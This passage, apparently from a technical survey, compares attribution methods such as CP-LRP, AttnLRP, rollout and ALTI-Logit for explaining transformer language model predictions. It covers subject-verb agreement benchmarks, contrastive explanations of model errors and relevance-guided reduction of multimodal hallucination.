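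The causal mask does not fully explain rollout's poor results, because rollout also finds the answer no more often than chance on Flan-T5, whose encoder reads the passage in both directions. Rollout's older problems, such as high attention to tokens that carry little content, seem a better explanation there.

### Why gradient weighting overtakes CP-LRP

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, CP-LRP beats gradient-weighted rollout on every dataset. But gradient-weighted rollout scores higher on Wikipedia and with Mixtral, and slightly higher with Flan-T5. On film reviews, the only kind of text both papers used, CP-LRP is still ahead with Llama 2, but its lead of 0.11 is not much larger than the two scores' standard errors (0.04 and 0.05). Since the order changes between two tasks on the same language model, the architecture cannot be the only cause.

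Evidence against a class probably matters more in sentiment classification than in the Wikipedia test. Suppose that in a four-word review, "superb" raises the probability of a positive classification from 0.5 to 0.9, "thin" lowers it to 0.6, and the other two words have no effect. CP-LRP gives "thin" a negative score, so the test restores it last and the mean probability is 0.76. Gradient-weighted rollout clips negative values, so it scores "thin" at zero, the same as the neutral words. If the test happens to restore "thin" second, the mean falls to 0.64. The Wikipedia test follows the logit of a single next token among thousands, and a word that favours another token need not lower that logit, so clipping may reduce fidelity less there.

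The architecture also matters, because Llama 2 and Mixtral have gated MLPs, and CP-LRP holds the gates constant as well as the attention weights. Gradient-weighted rollout differentiates through both, so the gradient of an attention weight includes any effect it has on later gates and attention. The earlier ablation is consistent with this, since switching only the attention layers to AttnLRP's rules raised CP-LRP's Wikipedia score to 9.49, close to gradient-weighted rollout's 9.79.

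Ali and colleagues' version of CP-LRP also lacked the identity rule for activation functions. Adding that rule should help CP-LRP, so this difference is unlikely to explain why it performed worse.

The fidelity of Gradient×Input dropped much further than that of CP-LRP, from better than gradient-weighted rollout to almost random. The analysis of normalisation predicts this drop for a pre-norm model like Llama 2, where Gradient×Input loses nearly all the relevance that enters a block. A comparison on small classifiers is therefore a poor guide to which method will work on a large decoder.

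### Finding the subject of a verb

Deleting words produces unnatural text, so Arras and colleagues left the text intact and checked whether the heatmap highlights a word that ought to matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the plural verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". They took about 29,000 natural sentences, used a parser to find the subject of each verb, and explained the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the form with the opposite number. They scored only the sentences for which the model gave the correct form the higher logit.

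One of their four measures is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if its subject is the highest-ranked token, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/4 if it is fourth. Three sentences with these scores would average 0.58.

| Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
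| Gradient×Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on both Llama models, as is ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models. Gradient magnitude alone does slightly better than either LRP method on the smaller BERT. The random baseline is lower for BERT because its tokeniser splits the sentences into more tokens.

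ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much each attention block and MLP directly contributes to a word's logit. In a pre-norm model, the final vector at the last position is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs at that position, so multiplying each output by the word's output weights gives its direct contribution.

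ALTI-Logit assigns the MLPs' contributions to the MLPs themselves and traces them no further. It divides each attention block's contribution among the positions that the block attended to, holding the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant, as CP-LRP does. The vector at each of these positions already contains information from several tokens, so ALTI-Logit also uses a matrix for each layer that estimates how much each position contributed to the attention block's output. It multiplies these matrices across the lower layers, as rollout does.

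For example, suppose a logit of 6 consists of 2 from the MLPs and 4 from one attention block, with 3 of the 4 coming from position 1 and 1 from position 2. If the vector at position 2 is one quarter token 1 and three quarters token 2, then token 1 gets 3.25 and token 2 gets 0.75. These scores and the MLPs' 2 add up to the logit, but the heatmap omits the MLPs' contribution, which is a third of the total. Only the last step towards the logit depends on the chosen word, so the mixing matrices below it are the same whichever word is chosen.

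ALTI-Logit needs a second, specially written forward pass. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama but not to BERT, whose post-norm design would have required substantial changes.

It is unclear why the best method changes with the model family. Gated MLPs could be the reason, since Llama has them and GPT-2 does not, but AttnLRP still beats CP-LRP on BERT, which also lacks them. ALTI-Logit may do worse on Llama partly because it gives high relevance to the start-of-text marker, as it did alongside the subject in the example heatmaps. That would not explain why the error occurs in one family and not the other.

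The conclusion also depends on the measure. The share of positive relevance that falls on the subject is at most 0.41 for every method and model. Even when a map ranks the subject first, most of its positive relevance falls on other tokens. Some of that may be correct, because a determiner such as "these" also shows whether the subject is singular or plural. Arras and colleagues also tried counting a token as correct if the subject had a positive score and every other token had a score of zero or below. AttnLRP and CP-LRP both did worse than random by that measure, so the sign of a score doesn't separate the subject from the rest of the sentence.

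Mistakes in the reference answers can affect scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier version of this benchmark always treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to another one. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 with that version, compared with 0.81 after the correction.

### Explaining errors on realistic tasks

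Most of these tests cover correct predictions, but users often want to know why a model went wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) applied AttnLRP to failures of the Qwen3 language models. It explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative, so the resulting heatmap is the difference between the two tokens' heatmaps. If a word has a relevance of 0.5 for the wrong token and 1.5 for the better one, its contrastive score is −1, which means the word pushed the model away from the error.

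In one case, the task was to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where " and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a strongly negative score, but it had one only in the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In other cases, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token, such as a bracket in a programming task.

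Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. A pair of a wrong token and an alternative was suitable only if replacing the wrong token with the alternative led the model back to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Most failures did not meet these conditions.

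| Benchmark | Failures | Usable for attribution | Mean input length, tokens | Result for the usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 | Input heatmap explained most |
| GAIA2, agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 | Input heatmap explained most |
| EvalPlus, programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 | Input heatmap explained most |
| MATH, mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 | Many remained unexplained |

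The method needs a single wrong token with a clear alternative, so only about 196 of the 926 failures (21%) could be tested. An answer that goes wrong gradually over several steps has no such token. On the first three benchmarks, the heatmap explained most of the tested cases, which amounts to between 9% and 21% of all the failures.

Tan and colleagues traced relevance between layers when the input heatmap did not explain an error. A 0.6-billion-parameter model had to repeat a request and then answer it, but after repeating it, the model began again with "First" instead of answering. The heatmap contained plenty of relevance on both sides. The layer-by-layer trace showed that the evidence for the correct token caught up at layer 16, before several later additions put "First" ahead by 5.25 logits. The trace does not explain why those later layers favoured "First".

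On MATH, even the trace often failed. One model, approximating 1.0175²⁰, wrote "1.4" and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Every number it needed was in the text, so the error must lie in the calculation, which input-token scores cannot show. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons in such cases.

The researchers counted a case as explained when they could see a recognisable pattern in the map. This is a judgement about plausibility, though two of them checked each finding. Masking the highest-ranked tokens, about two on average, was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token, which is more direct evidence of fidelity. The natural way to judge how much of this effect is due to the ranking would be to compare it with masking two random tokens.

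They also found that larger models, which corrected most of the IFEval errors, gave more negative relevance to the instruction, the request and the answer so far. This follows partly from the method, because the scores approximately add up to the logit difference. When a larger model makes that difference negative, some of the relevance must be negative too. Its location is more informative. The instruction's net relevance was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones.

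The start-of-text marker is also a problem here, because it and other special tokens often received so much relevance that Tan and colleagues left them out when scaling the heatmaps. This makes the words easier to compare, but the visible scores no longer account for the whole logit difference.

### Using relevance against hallucination

If relevance reflects what a model uses, changing the relevance should change the model's behaviour predictably. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* applies this idea to models that answer questions about images or sound. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't there, which the paper links to relying too little on the image or recording compared with the text.

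The method is called LIME but is unrelated to the masking method for images with the same name. Before the model outputs each token, the method computes AttnLRP scores and makes small changes to the keys and values in every layer so that more relevance goes to the image or audio tokens. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones. After seven such adjustments, the model outputs the token, and the method discards the changes and starts again for the next one.

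| Test on images from COCO | Model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes/no answers about whether an object is present (POPE) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.83% | 87.89% |
| Captions with an invented object (CHAIR) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 42.7% |
| Real objects mentioned in captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.2% | 72% |
| Captions with an invented object (CHAIR) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6% | 21.2% |
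| Real objects mentioned in captions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.1% | 56.5% |

LLaVA's captions may have improved partly because they mentioned fewer objects, since they also left out more real ones. This trade-off did not appear with Qwen2.5-VL. The method also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.19% to 63.36% on questions about whether a particular sound occurs in a recording, with the absent sounds chosen at random.

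The accuracy gains are better evidence than the change in the heatmaps, because the method directly optimises the heatmaps. The share of relevance on LLaVA's image tokens rose from 0.10 to 0.17, as intended. More surprisingly, the proportion of image relevance inside the queried object's bounding box rose from 0.27 to 0.351, although the method is not given the object's location. A version given the correct region reached 0.37.

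These results support a connection between relevance and what the model uses, but other signals can produce much of the same effect. On the yes/no test, two earlier methods that change the model's internal states without computing relevance, MemVR and V-ITI, reached 86.93% and 87.00%, less than one percentage point below the relevance-based method. Running the same optimisation with attention weights or plain gradients in place of AttnLRP would show how much the choice of relevance rule contributes. The relevance-based method also requires a lot of computation, because each adjustment differentiates through a calculation that already contains a backward pass.
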